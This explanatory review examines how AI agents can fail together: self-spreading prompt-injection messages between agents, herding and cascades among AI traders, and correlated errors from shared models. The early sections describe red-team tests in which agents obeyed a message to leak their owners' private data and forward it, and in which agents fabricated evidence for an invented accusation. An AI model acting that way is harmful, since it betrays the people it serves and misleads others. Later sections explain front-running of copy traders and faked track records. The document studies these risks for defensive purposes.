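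This is the best evidence so far from outside a laboratory, but it covers only public posts with recognisable wording. It would miss an infection passed through private messages or files. The number of attempts is also fairly small. If we treat the 400 authors as independent attempts, seeing no outbreaks is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.7%, which would produce about 70 outbreaks in 10,000 attempts.

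Papadopoulos and colleagues add that attackers often have easier options. If several agents share a machine, taking over one of them may be enough, and on a public forum an attacker can post the same message many times. They expect this to change as companies use more specialised agents, because the only way to reach an agent with special permissions may then be through the agents it works with. An agent that can place orders is one example.

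Private messages gave a worse result in a test described in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026). The test ran on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting, messaging and trading goods for weeks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. The testers sent one agent a message that asked it to hand over its owner's private data and forward the request to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

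Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) write in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a follow-up from the same company, that such messages passed through more than 100 agents. The original report gives the number as six, and the follow-up may have confused the number of agents reached with the size of the platform. Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so R could not exceed 1 even if every agent complied. The test therefore shows a persistent chain but not a growing outbreak.

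Some agents in the Microsoft study also became resistant. One began to post warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its owner's data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the most popular posts on the forum, and other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Protective ideas can apparently spread through the same channels as harmful ones. But only a few agents started the resistance, and Microsoft Research gives no refusal rates from before and after the manifesto, so we don't know how much protection it added.

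Agents that resist harmful instructions can also still spread false claims. In another test on the platform, an attacker got one agent to post an invented accusation against a second agent and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents made up further evidence. No agent had to adopt an instruction or pass one on, so a warning about self-spreading messages would have done little. A false rumour about a company could spread the same way on a trading network.

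### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Channel | Models | Where the message was stored | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Direct messages, web links, add-ons | Five, none below 40% success | Settings file that loads automatically | 3.0 to 4.8 hops on average, with a cap of 5 |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Documents that people pass on | Four, with a text tuned to each | Private memory and the documents | 38% to 98% of assistants in small groups |
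| Papadopoulos and colleagues, coding team | Mainly direct messages | Six, three of which rejected AI dominance | Memory file | Rarely past the first hop in the restricted layout |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, chain | Direct messages | Mainly Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Mostly standing instructions that load automatically | 10 hops, and 20 in the longest runs |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, imitation of Moltbook | Public posts | Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Standing instructions or other files | No second infection without a script |
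| Microsoft Research | Direct messages | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 versions | Persistent context | All six agents in the test group |

With direct messages, AgentWorm succeeded in 55% of its trials, and the chain experiment had the same rate for agents that kept the message in their standing instructions. The match is partly luck, since the two studies used different models and Zhang and colleagues also required the target to carry out a harmful task. Still, the researchers seem to disagree more about how many agents are susceptible than about how often a good message works on a susceptible agent.

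The choice of model probably explains much of that disagreement. DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both studies and did badly in both. Sonnet 4.6 took up a benign idea in the coding team, but it rejected the idea of AI dominance there and was immune in the chain. All five of Zhang and colleagues' models, however, succumbed fairly often. A model can also look resistant because nobody has tuned a text to it. Papadopoulos and colleagues tuned their texts to Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, then tried them on other models. In the document study, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna succumbed only after a very long search. Sonnet 4.6 is the best-supported case of real resistance, because the team ran a separate search against it, which also failed.

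In all the studies, the message spreads best when it sits in a file that loads automatically and reaches the next agent unchanged. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports three-hop chains between different agent programs, also through stored files. Spreading the message by persuasion through a crowded public feed is hardest. The AgentWorm results are therefore more relevant than the Moltbook ones to a firm whose agents share files and add-ons.

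The hop counts are the least comparable figures in the table. In the runs with the longest chains, 20 new agents met infected ones at every hop, and the chain continued if any of them caught the infection. At a 50% infection rate, the chance that all 20 escape at any given hop is about one in a million, so a chain should be expected to reach hop 20. If each infected agent met only one new agent, the infection would last one hop on average at the same rate.

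### More agents, more variants

The main reply to this view is that a larger population gives a harmful message more chances to produce a version that spreads better. Wu and colleagues' point about rare deviations applies here too. If one in 10,000 infections produces a version with an R above 1, one is unlikely to appear in 100 infections but will probably appear in 10,000. Many of these versions would still die out early by chance, but the risk rises with the number of infections, even though the original message doesn't change.

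There is some evidence that messages improve as they spread. In the 20-hop runs, agents sometimes edited the message before saving it. For two of the four actions, some surviving versions spread better than the original when the researchers compared them over 50 meetings each. The setting was artificial because the researchers erased every file except the standing instructions between hops.

Huang and colleagues found that unusual attacks can work where familiar ones fail. They generated about 30,000 odd bargaining tactics from Wikipedia articles and used them against a GPT-5 agent selling coffee beans. The agent sometimes sold at a loss when faced with these tactics, though GPT-5 never made a losing deal in 1,000 rounds against a copy of itself without them. None of the tactics had to spread to another agent, so the experiment supports only the first half of the argument, that a wide enough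 search finds weaknesses that ordinary testing misses.

The argument fails if no effective variant exists, because more attempts would not find one. The searches against Sonnet 4.6 and warned Haiku agents are consistent with this, but they may simply have been too small to find one. Defenders can adapt too, and a developer can update the warning in every agent at once.

To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to measure R, the average number of agents that each infected agent goes on to infect, in a network of agents that use different models and have ordinary work to do. They would need to tune texts to each model with the same amount of search and send them, both as messages and as shared files, to agents with and without the warning. They would also have to follow each infection past the second hop and check separately whether the harmful aim survived. They could then repeat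 the test with ten times as much search. If R stayed below 1 for warned agents on both channels, the view that infection is limited would be right about networks of that kind. If R rose above 1, the present limits would mostly reflect how little effort attackers have made so far.

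## The view that agents follow one another

An agent that refuses every instruction from strangers may still copy what they do. If it sees that six other accounts have just sold a stock, it may sell too, though none of them sent it a message. A filter for harmful text can't prevent this, and neither can warning the agent about requests to pass something on.

Economists developed the theory of herding in the early 1990s to explain why people who reason well can all make the same mistake. They argued that copying others often benefits the individual, even when it harms the group. If AI agents reason about other traders in the same way, one malicious agent could mislead many others by acting first.

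### Why a sensible agent copies

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), people face the same decision in turn, and each sees what the earlier people chose but not what they knew. In one example, 100 diners choose between two restaurants, A and B, and public opinion slightly favours A. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, but the one whose information favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner's information cancels out the first diner's choice, so she follows public opinion and also goes to A. Everyone after her can work out that she would have gone to A whatever she knew, so they learn nothing from her choice, face the same decision she did, and go to A too.

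Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) gave this process its usual name, the information cascade, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Once a cascade begins, observers learn nothing new from later people's choices, because those people would have chosen the same way whatever information they had.

Copying can also protect a reputation. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) considers managers whose employers can't tell directly who is skilled. It assumes that skilled managers tend to receive the same information, while unskilled ones receive noise. A manager who loses money therefore looks less skilled if he loses it alone than if everybody else does too, because a shared loss can be put down to bad luck. A manager who cares about his career may copy a colleague even when he thinks the colleague is wrong.

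A fund manager who worries about his career might tell his AI agent to stay close to what rival funds hold. The agent would then herd because of the manager's incentives, but from the outside this would look just like a cascade. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) treats reputation, cascades and traders' direct effects on one another's profits as separate explanations for similar trading.

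### A cascade, step by step

Suppose a stock is equally likely to be good or bad. Agents decide in turn whether to buy or sell it at a fixed price. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and each can see all earlier choices. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal. The stock is in fact good, so buying is right.

Agent 1 has only its own signal to follow, so it buys with a 70% chance. Agent 2 can infer agent 1's signal from that choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice, and if not, the two signals cancel out and it follows its own. Agent 2 follows its own signal either way, so later agents can infer both signals.

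| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | Buys | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | A correct cascade begins |
| Sells | Sells | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | A wrong cascade begins |
| Buys | Sells | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | The choices cancel out |
| Sells | Buys | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | The choices cancel out |

In the wrong cascade, agent 3 sees two sales. If its own signal is to buy, it has two sell signals against one buy signal. The chance of that combination is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if the stock is good and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if it is bad. Given these signals, the probability that the stock is bad is 0.147 / (0.063 + 0.147) = 70%, so agent 3 ignores its own signal and sells. Agent 4 realises that agent 3 would have sold either way, so it learns nothing from that sale. Even with a buy signal, agent 4 faces the same two-to-one evidence and sells too, as does every later agent.

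When the first two choices cancel out, agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1 was, and the process starts again. If w is the chance that a wrong cascade eventually forms, then

w = 0.09 + 0.42w

and so w = 0.09 / 0.58, or about 16%. A cascade of one kind or the other forms quickly. The chance that the first ten agents get through without one is 0.42 to the fifth power, or about 1.3%.

This is a good result for an individual agent. Copying roughly halves its error rate from the 30% it would have if it relied on its own signal, so an owner who cared only about their own agent would want it to copy. The group does badly, though, because nearly all of its signals go unused in a cascade. If 101 agents pooled their signals and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 tries. The rule for balanced evidence also matters. If agent 2 tossed a coin whenever its signal conflicted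 with agent 1's choice, its choice would be less informative, and the chance of a wrong cascade would rise to about 25%.

Now let agent 1 be malicious, so that it always sells this good stock, and suppose the others don't know this. There is a 30% chance that agent 2's signal is wrong. Agent 2 then sells as well, and a wrong cascade begins. There is a 70% chance that agent 2's signal is right. It then buys, the two choices cancel out, and agent 3 starts afresh with the usual 15.5% chance that things go wrong later. The total is

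0.3 + 0.7 × 0.155 = 0.409

or about 41%. One dishonest choice raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 16% to 41%, and the malicious agent doesn't have to do anything else. An attacker who controlled both of the first two accounts would succeed every time, because agent 3 would see two sales and ignore its own signal.

The attack depends on the malicious agent acting early and going unrecognised. If the other agents knew that agent 1 was malicious, they would ignore its choice and the figure would go back to 16%.

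Cascades are also easy to break. Even after 500 agents have joined, the cascade is still based on only the two signals that started it. One public report as reliable as a single private signal would be enough to make agents with contrary signals act on them again. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fads can end abruptly. The fragility also suggests a simple defence, since a company could stop a cascade of hundreds of agents by quickly publishing a reliable correction.

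### What a moving price changes

Unlike the price in that example, a stock's price moves. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that the simple cascade cannot happen when the price adjusts to every trade. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) presents a version of Avery and Zemsky's model with the same 70% signals.

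In this version the stock will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. A market maker, a dealer who trades with everyone, sets the price at the stock's expected value given all the trades so far. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase, and reaches 84.5 after a second. Agent 3 now receives a bad signal. With two good signals and one bad one, it values the stock at 70, as it would in the simple cascade. It would buy at a fixed price of 50, but the price is now 84.5, so it sells.

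After any sequence of trades, the price already includes everything the earlier trades revealed, so a good signal puts an agent's valuation above the price and a bad signal puts it below. Agents therefore keep acting on their own signals, each trade adds information, and the price tends towards the true value. A malicious agent that buys a worthless stock would push the price up for a while, but the agents after it would mostly receive bad signals and sell, leaving the malicious agent with a loss.

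Herding returns when traders know something that the market maker doesn't. Suppose there is usually no news about the stock, and most trades come from people who buy and sell at random. When news does arrive, the traders who receive signals know it has, but the market maker can't be sure. In the version that Hansen and Lee use, the market maker initially puts the chance of news at only 15%, so it treats each purchase as probably random and barely raises the price. By their formulas, two purchases lift the price to about 58. An informed trader who knows that the earlier purchases were probably informed too would value the stock at about 69 even with a bad signal, so it ignores the signal and buys.

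This kind of herding is temporary. The market maker gradually realizes that there is news, the price adjusts, and private signals start to matter again. Herding can return if investors choose when to trade, because each may wait to see what the others do.

The simple cascade therefore describes heavy trading in a well-known company poorly. It better describes choices whose price doesn't change with each decision, such as an owner's choice of a model or news feed for a trading agent. So a malicious agent might do better to get owners to copy one another in adopting a compromised data service than to mislead the market about a large stock.

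### Imitation without evidence

In a cascade, agents copy one another because others may know something they don't. Two older models assume that agents adopt one another's choices without that reason, which may be closer to how an LLM reacts to a discussion full of confident opinions.

Kirman (1993), in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, started from a puzzle about ants. When ants have two identical sources of food, most of them crowd around one source, and later most of them switch to the other. In his model, two randomly chosen ants meet at each step, and one of them recruits the other with probability h. An ant may also change its mind without meeting anyone, with a small probability ε. In a group of N ants, the crowd spends most of its time near unanimity if

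ε < h / (N − 1)

With 100 agents and a 50% chance of recruitment, the crowd swings from one side to the other if agents spontaneously change their minds in fewer than about 0.5% of steps. Nearly everyone ends up on one side even though neither option is better, no news arrives and no agent is malicious. A sudden rush into a stock is therefore not in itself a sign of an attack.

The argument also has a limit, because the formula's threshold shrinks as the group grows. With 10,000 agents it is about 0.005%, so chance meetings between pairs would keep the group close to unanimity only if its members hardly ever changed their minds independently. But agents that all watch the same ranking of successful traders don't meet in pairs, so one account can influence thousands at once.

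The other model is the voter model with one zealot, an agent that never changes its opinion. Every other agent holds one of two opinions and repeatedly replaces it with that of a randomly chosen neighbour. Mobilia (2003), in *Does a Single Zealot Affect an Infinite Group of Voters?*, studied this model on an infinite grid. On a line or a flat grid, the zealot eventually wins everyone over, but in three dimensions its influence fades with distance.

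An agent copies its opinion from a neighbour, which had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. Traced backwards, this chain is a random path through the network, and if it ever reaches the zealot, the opinion came from the zealot. A random path on a line or flat grid is certain to reach any given point eventually, but in three dimensions it may never do so.

In a finite network where everyone can reach everyone else, every agent eventually adopts the opinion of the zealot, the one agent that never changes its own. Suppose every other agent copies one of 100 agents at random in each round, and one of those 100 is the zealot. If we trace an opinion back through the agents it was copied from, each step has a 1% chance of reaching the zealot. After 300 rounds, about 95% of agents hold an opinion that came from the zealot.

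The model assumes that agents have no evidence of their own and never notice when an opinion loses them money. It also assumes that no second zealot holds the opposite opinion. If one does, the network never settles, and on average half of the agents hold each opinion. A few agents that always act on their own research could therefore protect a network of imitators.

### Copy trading

Some brokers offer copy trading, in which a customer picks a leader and the broker automatically repeats the leader's orders in the customer's account, scaled to the amount of money in it. eToro, one of the brokers that now let customers connect AI agents, offers this. The follower decides only whom to follow, and after that no one uses the follower's private signal.

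A dishonest leader can profit by trading just ahead of the followers. Suppose a thinly traded stock costs $10.00 and every 1,000 shares bought or sold move its price by one cent. The leader trades 10,000 shares, and each of 1,000 followers copies every order with 100 shares.

| Step | Shares | Price moves | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader buys | 10,000 | $10.00 to $10.10 | $10.05 |
| Followers buy | 100,000 | $10.10 to $11.10 | $10.60 |
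| Leader sells | 10,000 | $11.10 to $11.00 | $11.05 |
| Followers sell | 100,000 | $11.00 to $10.00 | $10.50 |

The leader makes a dollar a share, or $10,000. The followers lose ten cents a share, or $10 each, which also totals $10,000. The stock ends where it began, and most followers would probably blame a $10 loss on bad luck. In a real market, other traders would notice the rise and sell into it, which would reduce the leader's profit. The scheme therefore works best in stocks that few informed traders watch.

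The same trick is much older than automatic copying. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the US Supreme Court considered an investment adviser who bought shares shortly before he recommended them in his newsletter. The price rose within days as readers bought, and he sold at a profit. The Court held that the regulator could require him to disclose the practice. His readers still had to decide to buy and then place an order, whereas automatic copying removes both the decision and the delay.

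A leader also needs a record that attracts followers, and an attacker can produce one without any skill. The attacker could open 1,024 accounts and have each make ten random bets at even odds. On average, one account would win all ten. The attacker would then advertise that account and abandon the rest. This would easily fool an AI agent that picks leaders by past performance, and agents also make it cheaper to run a thousand accounts. Because a follower sees only the winning account, the best protection is probably for the broker to delay or limit copied orders in thinly traded stocks.

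### Whether AI agents herd

Copy trading produces herding by design. It is less clear whether AI agents herd when they decide for themselves. Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, tested this by repeating a laboratory experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had published in 2009. In the original, 32 finance professionals in London traded in groups of eight. Hansen and Lee used LLMs in place of the professionals (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro).

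The market was the one described above, with 70% signals and a price that adjusted to each trade. Before each trade, every participant said what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one, which showed directly whether the signal made any difference. A participant that would buy in both cases was in a cascade.

| Behaviour | Humans, news certain | AI, news certain | Humans, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain |
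|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed its signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one signal, did not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Made the same trade with either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Did not trade with either signal | 12% | Under 1% | 17% | 0% |

The models relied on their own signals more than the professionals did. They never herded in this main experiment. In every cascade of theirs, they traded against the crowd, for example by buying after a run of sales. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI could lead to fewer bubbles caused by people following the herd.

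The averages combine models that behaved very differently. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%. Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 followed theirs in 38% and 37%, less often than humans did. Those two models often acted on one signal and declined to trade on the other.

The reasons the models gave make their avoidance of herding look less like good judgment and more like a failure to learn from earlier trades. In nearly two thirds of decisions, they calculated the stock's value from the signal alone, which gives 70 for a good signal and 30 for a bad one. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after five trades by other agents, four of them sales. Two agents were still willing to buy with a bad signal, because 15.52 is less than 30.

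This failure cost the models money when the news was uncertain. Following the crowd would have been better in 37% of those decisions, but the models never did it. Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stayed fixed at 50, as in the simple cascade, and the models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. A malicious first mover would have had almost no influence on them, but they would also have kept making the 30% of errors that copying could have reduced.

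A trading firm would probably tune such a model for profit. When Hansen and Lee told the models in the prompt when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the uncertain market. Their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. Herding was now optimal in 82% of decisions, up from 37%, probably because each agent that followed made the record of past trades more one-sided. Tuning for profit could therefore bring back the herding that the untuned models lacked. But real firms don't know when herding is optimal, so their agents would have to guess, and a malicious agent could try to influence the guess.

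One model also herded without being told to. Hansen and Lee reversed the usual colours of the signals, so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. Llama 3 then bought at a price of 99 despite a bad signal, and gave the rising price and the earlier purchases as its reasons. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong with these colours, while Claude 3.7 behaved as before. It seems that a model that follows its own information when the situation is clear may follow other agents when the information is confusing. This possibility is worrying because information is usually confusing in a crisis.

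The four models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models that trade today. The finding that a few lines of instruction can make models herd will probably hold for longer, because owners will still write instructions for newer models.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in 2026, look at a different situation. Investors in a fund must decide whether to withdraw their money now or leave it in. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a discount, which hurts those who stay. There are 50 investors, of whom 30 are active and choose at the same moment. For each dollar invested, one who withdraws gets $1, and one who stays gets

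2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1, and W is the number of investors who withdraw. If θ is 0.6 and nobody withdraws, staying pays $1.20. If 20 others withdraw, it pays exactly $1.00, and if 29 do, it pays about 79 cents. So an investor should leave if it expects more than 20 others to leave. Below a θ of 0.5 everyone should withdraw, and above 0.77 everyone should stay. In between, both outcomes are stable, and the right choice depends on what the others will do.

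Anand and colleagues first used simple learning programs, which tried both staying in the fund and withdrawing over 500,000 rounds and tracked what each action paid. The programs acted in unison. When the fund could fail and pay nothing, they all withdrew, even in many cases where staying was better whatever the others did. After a few total losses, each program learned to avoid staying, and once it stopped trying that action, it could not discover that staying usually paid. This was correlated error rather than herding, because the programs learned the same lesson from similar losses without copying one another.

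The LLM investors, 30 copies of DeepSeek R1, did almost the opposite. In the middle range they split, although all had received identical prompts. Some expected the others to stay and stayed too, while the rest expected withdrawals and withdrew. When each investor received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the economy, they all followed the same rule and withdrew if the reading fell below a certain level. Their withdrawals then closely matched the theory.

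The investors in this study had nobody to imitate, so the results can't settle whether AI agents run together and shouldn't be read as evidence against Hansen and Lee's study. They do show a way to mislead agents that never copy. An LLM investor that calculates correctly will withdraw if it believes that 21 others are about to, so a malicious agent only has to make that belief plausible. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Ruano and Rajan, 2026) makes a related criticism of standard theories of bank runs. These theories explain why depositors have a reason to run together, but offer little guidance on how beliefs spread from one depositor to the next.

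Experiments in which LLM traders set the price among themselves have given mixed results. Hansen and Lee cite work by Henning and colleagues (2025), in which LLM traders tended to keep prices near fundamental value. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which put six agents through 50 rounds of a standard pricing experiment, found that behaviour varied widely between models. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that LLM traders showed many of the biases seen in human investors, and that these biases together produced familiar market-wide patterns. The paper is mainly about bubbles, but a bubble doesn't prove herding, because traders who each expect a rising price to keep rising will produce one even if they pay no attention to one another.

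The clearest examples of LLM agents following one another are still the invented accusation on Microsoft's test platform and the attack on Hugging Face. Neither happened in a market, and in both the agents could read what the others wrote. Hansen and Lee's agents saw only a list of trades. Agents may follow an argument much more readily than a list of trades. If so, a malicious trader would do better to explain its trades publicly than just to make them.

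Even mild imitation can have a large effect once it feeds on itself. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe a "social multiplier" that grows as agents defer more to their peers. A simple version shows how it works. Let s be the share of agents that would sell on their own information, and let d be the weight that each agent gives to what the others are doing. The share that ends up selling is

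s / (1 − d)

If 4% of agents would sell on their own and d is 0.5, then 8% sell. If d is 0.9, 40% sell. Nagaraj and Lee are particularly concerned that deference might rise under stress. In this example, a rise in d from 0.5 to 0.9 would multiply the number of sellers by five without any new information about the stock. Their work is theoretical, and its numbers are only illustrations. For the untuned models in Hansen and Lee's main experiment, d was about zero or slightly negative, since the few that responded to the crowd traded against it. For the agents instructed to herd when it was profitable, d was well above zero.

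## The view that shared models are the main danger

People who see shared models as the main danger worry more about common exposure, in which many agents depend on one model or news feed, than about infection or herding. The LLM traders in Hansen and Lee's main experiment fell into cascades less often than the human professionals did, but that wouldn't protect a market in which all the LLM traders misread the same report.

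*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) puts correlated behaviour first among the new systemic risks that agents bring. Agents with similar models and overlapping training data may converge on the same strategy without any agreement between the firms that deploy them. The paper claims that correlated behaviour among people, by contrast, is always intentional. That is too strong, since the diners in Banerjee's example also crowd into one restaurant without agreeing to. But people usually bring different experience to a decision, unlike two copies of a model.

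Common exposure also changes what an attacker would target. Planting a false report on a feed that 300 agents all read takes one success, instead of the 300 needed to persuade them one at a time.

### Errors that don't average out

A large group is often more accurate than its members because their mistakes cancel. If one agent values a $100 share at $104 and another values it at $96, the average is right. If both value it at $104, the average is $4 too high, and adding a third agent with the same estimate doesn't reduce the error.

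Ross, So and colleagues (2026) express this as a formula in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They split each agent's trade into a part that pushes the price towards fundamental value and a remainder, loosely the agent's error. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error, or how widely it scatters. Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

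The variance of the average error of N agents is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different agents, each with covariance ρσ². So

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as agents join. The second doesn't contain N, so it sets a floor that remains however large the group becomes.

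Ross and colleagues measured real models and found that a single model's error had a variance of 0.021 and that the floor was 0.010, so ρ is 0.010 / 0.021, or about 0.48. With four agents, the variance is 0.011 / 4 + 0.010, or about 0.0128.

| Number of agents | Variance with correlated errors | Variance with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 4 | 0.0128 | 0.0053 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

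A hundred correlated agents would cut the variance by 52%, compared with 99% for a hundred independent ones, and the first four would account for 39%. Even an unlimited number of correlated agents would only reduce the variance from 0.021 to 0.010, a factor of 2.1, which makes them about as accurate as two independent agents. Ross and colleagues checked the formula on groups of up to eight models, so the last row is an extrapolation.

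### Three experiments

These figures come from an experiment with seven models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers asked each model how it would trade in 64 invented situations, which differed in the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per situation, estimated how strongly each model reacted to the gap, and treated the rest of its behaviour as error. They compared the two models' errors in each of the 21 possible pairs.

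The more capable two models were on general benchmarks, the more closely their errors matched. Whether they came from the same company made no detectable difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers wouldn't address the main cause of correlated failures.

The data are too weak for that conclusion. The paper lists two models from each company, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The 21 pairs also aren't independent observations, because each model appears in six of them.

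The researchers also use "error" loosely. They removed each model's reaction to the price gap but not its reaction to analysts' opinions or price trends. If good models all buy a little more when analysts are favourable, their measured errors will match, even though buying more may be sensible. The errors of a weak model that answers erratically won't match those of other models. Part of the rise in correlation may therefore occur only because better models are less erratic.

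The second experiment placed LLM agents in a simulated market for one stock, alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The stock's fundamental value rose from $100 to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after another third. Each agent saw the price and a slightly inaccurate estimate of fundamental value. As more agents replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to fundamental value. When agents had replaced all of them, the average gap between price and fundamental value was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, but it traded the least for each dollar of mispricing, so it corrected the price more slowly.

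In the third experiment, the researchers added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read in each round. In one version, the comments conflicted, and the agents still improved pricing. In the other, every comment claimed that the displayed estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high, and agents were to trade on a lower figure. In that version, pricing error grew with the share of agents in the market. When all the traders were agents, it reached five to seven times the error with random traders alone.

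With mixed commentary, every order pushed the price in the right direction. The share fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet when the commentary was misleading.

### Why the same agents can help and harm

The second and third results are compatible because in both markets the agents estimated what the stock was worth and traded towards that estimate.

Suppose the price is $100 and the fundamental value has just risen to $120. An agent that trusts the displayed estimate buys. An agent that accepts that the estimate is 25% to 30% too high arrives at a value of $92 to $96, so it sells. With more agents in the market, the price moves more firmly towards the value they agree on, which is $120 in the first case and about $94 in the second. In terms of the formula, a larger group averages away each agent's private error in both cases, but it does not reduce the large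 shared error that the misleading commentary adds.

Agents' good record in ordinary conditions is poor evidence of how they will behave when the news they receive is wrong. That record could even add to the danger if it leads owners to give their agents more money.

Two features of the third experiment probably exaggerate the contrast. The random traders in the baseline read nothing, so the commentary could not mislead them. Human traders who read eight such comments in every round might also have sold, but the experiment had no human group. The commentary also told the agents how to trade, so it resembled prompt injection as well as false news.

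The experiment is also better evidence that a shared news feed is dangerous than that a shared model is. Each simulated market contained copies of only one model, but all three models failed, and a mixture of them would have read the same comments. Similarly, Ross and colleagues show mathematically that mixing model families removes the errors shared only within a family, but not those that all agents share because of their common surroundings. This fits Wang and Saxena's finding that models from three companies all sold after one fake headline.

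The market results come from few models and few runs, with five per condition in the second experiment and three in the third. There was one stock, and no trader tried to profit from the agents' mistakes. In a real market, somebody who knew the stock was worth $120 would buy it at $94. The researchers also did not vary the number of agents in the market, so they haven't tested whether the floor behaves there as the formula predicts.

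### The case for acting beforehand

Nagaraj and Lee apply the same reasoning to rare disasters, though their mathematical argument is preliminary. Both work in the Federal Reserve system but don't write on its behalf.

Suppose that each agent's independent mistakes cause an average of 0.15 units of harm per period, and that in 3% of periods a fault in the shared model adds one unit of harm per agent. In a very large group, the independent mistakes average out, so harm per agent is 0.15 in periods without the fault and 1.15 in periods with it. The fault occurs in three fifths of the worst 5% of periods, so the average harm per agent across those periods is 0.75. Without the shared fault it would be 0.15, and adding more agents doesn't remove this difference.

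Two agents with such a fault could disagree on every ordinary day and still fail together when it appears, so a low correlation in a test like the one with 64 situations wouldn't rule the fault out.

Nagaraj and Lee also show that links between agents have a contagion threshold, at the point where the reproduction number R is 1. Above the threshold, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share S of the network, where

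S = 1 − e^(−RS)

If R is 2, S is about 80%. The remaining 20% escape because, by chance, no infected agent passes the infection to them. Splitting the network into four isolated parts limits an outbreak that starts in one place to 20% of all agents, though an attacker who infects one agent in each part can still reach 80%. The split does not protect against a fault in a model that all four parts use.

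A deliberate attacker makes it more dangerous for many accounts to depend on the same model. If finding a weakness in a model takes the same effort whether 1,000 or 100,000 accounts depend on it, and the attacker's gain grows with the number of accounts, the most popular model is the best target.

In their most far-reaching conclusion, Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't reduce irreversible harm, so institutions must limit their shared dependence on any one model beforehand. In one of their examples, an agent can send irreversible payments of at least $50,000. In the worst conditions they consider, it does so wrongly in about 0.59% of sessions. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is then at least 0.59 × $50,000, or roughly $30,000, while the firm's limit is $2,500. More monitoring doesn't help because it changes neither the size nor the frequency of the payments.

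Nagaraj and Lee assume the last step, that review can't intercept the irreversible action. For a whole group of agents, they also assume that detection works only after the action. Their result about automatic guardrails depends on a related condition they call commit-exogeneity, which in effect means that no control on a running system changes how often the irreversible action occurs. Given these assumptions, the conclusion follows almost immediately.

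In one of their own simulations, which did not make the assumption, review could block payments in advance. Enough review brought the chance of a catastrophe below the firm's limit of one in 1,000 sessions. But the chance never fell below about 6.6 in 10,000, or about 660 catastrophes in a million sessions, so a firm with that many sessions would need something stronger.

In trading, the assumption holds for some controls and fails for others. An alarm or kill switch triggered after the exchange has filled an order is too late to stop the trade. A broker that checks each order before passing it on can stop a sale of 4,000 shares that should have been 400.

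Even under the assumption, firms have an alternative to reducing their shared dependence. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, the irreversible harm that the shared fault adds is proportional to

g × (1 − c)

where g is the share of agents exposed to the fault and c is the strength of prevention, from 0 for none to 1 if the action is impossible. Moving half of the agents to an unaffected model halves this harm. So does a preventive control with a strength of 0.5 on all of them. A firm could therefore keep a single model and take away its agents' power to make large payments.

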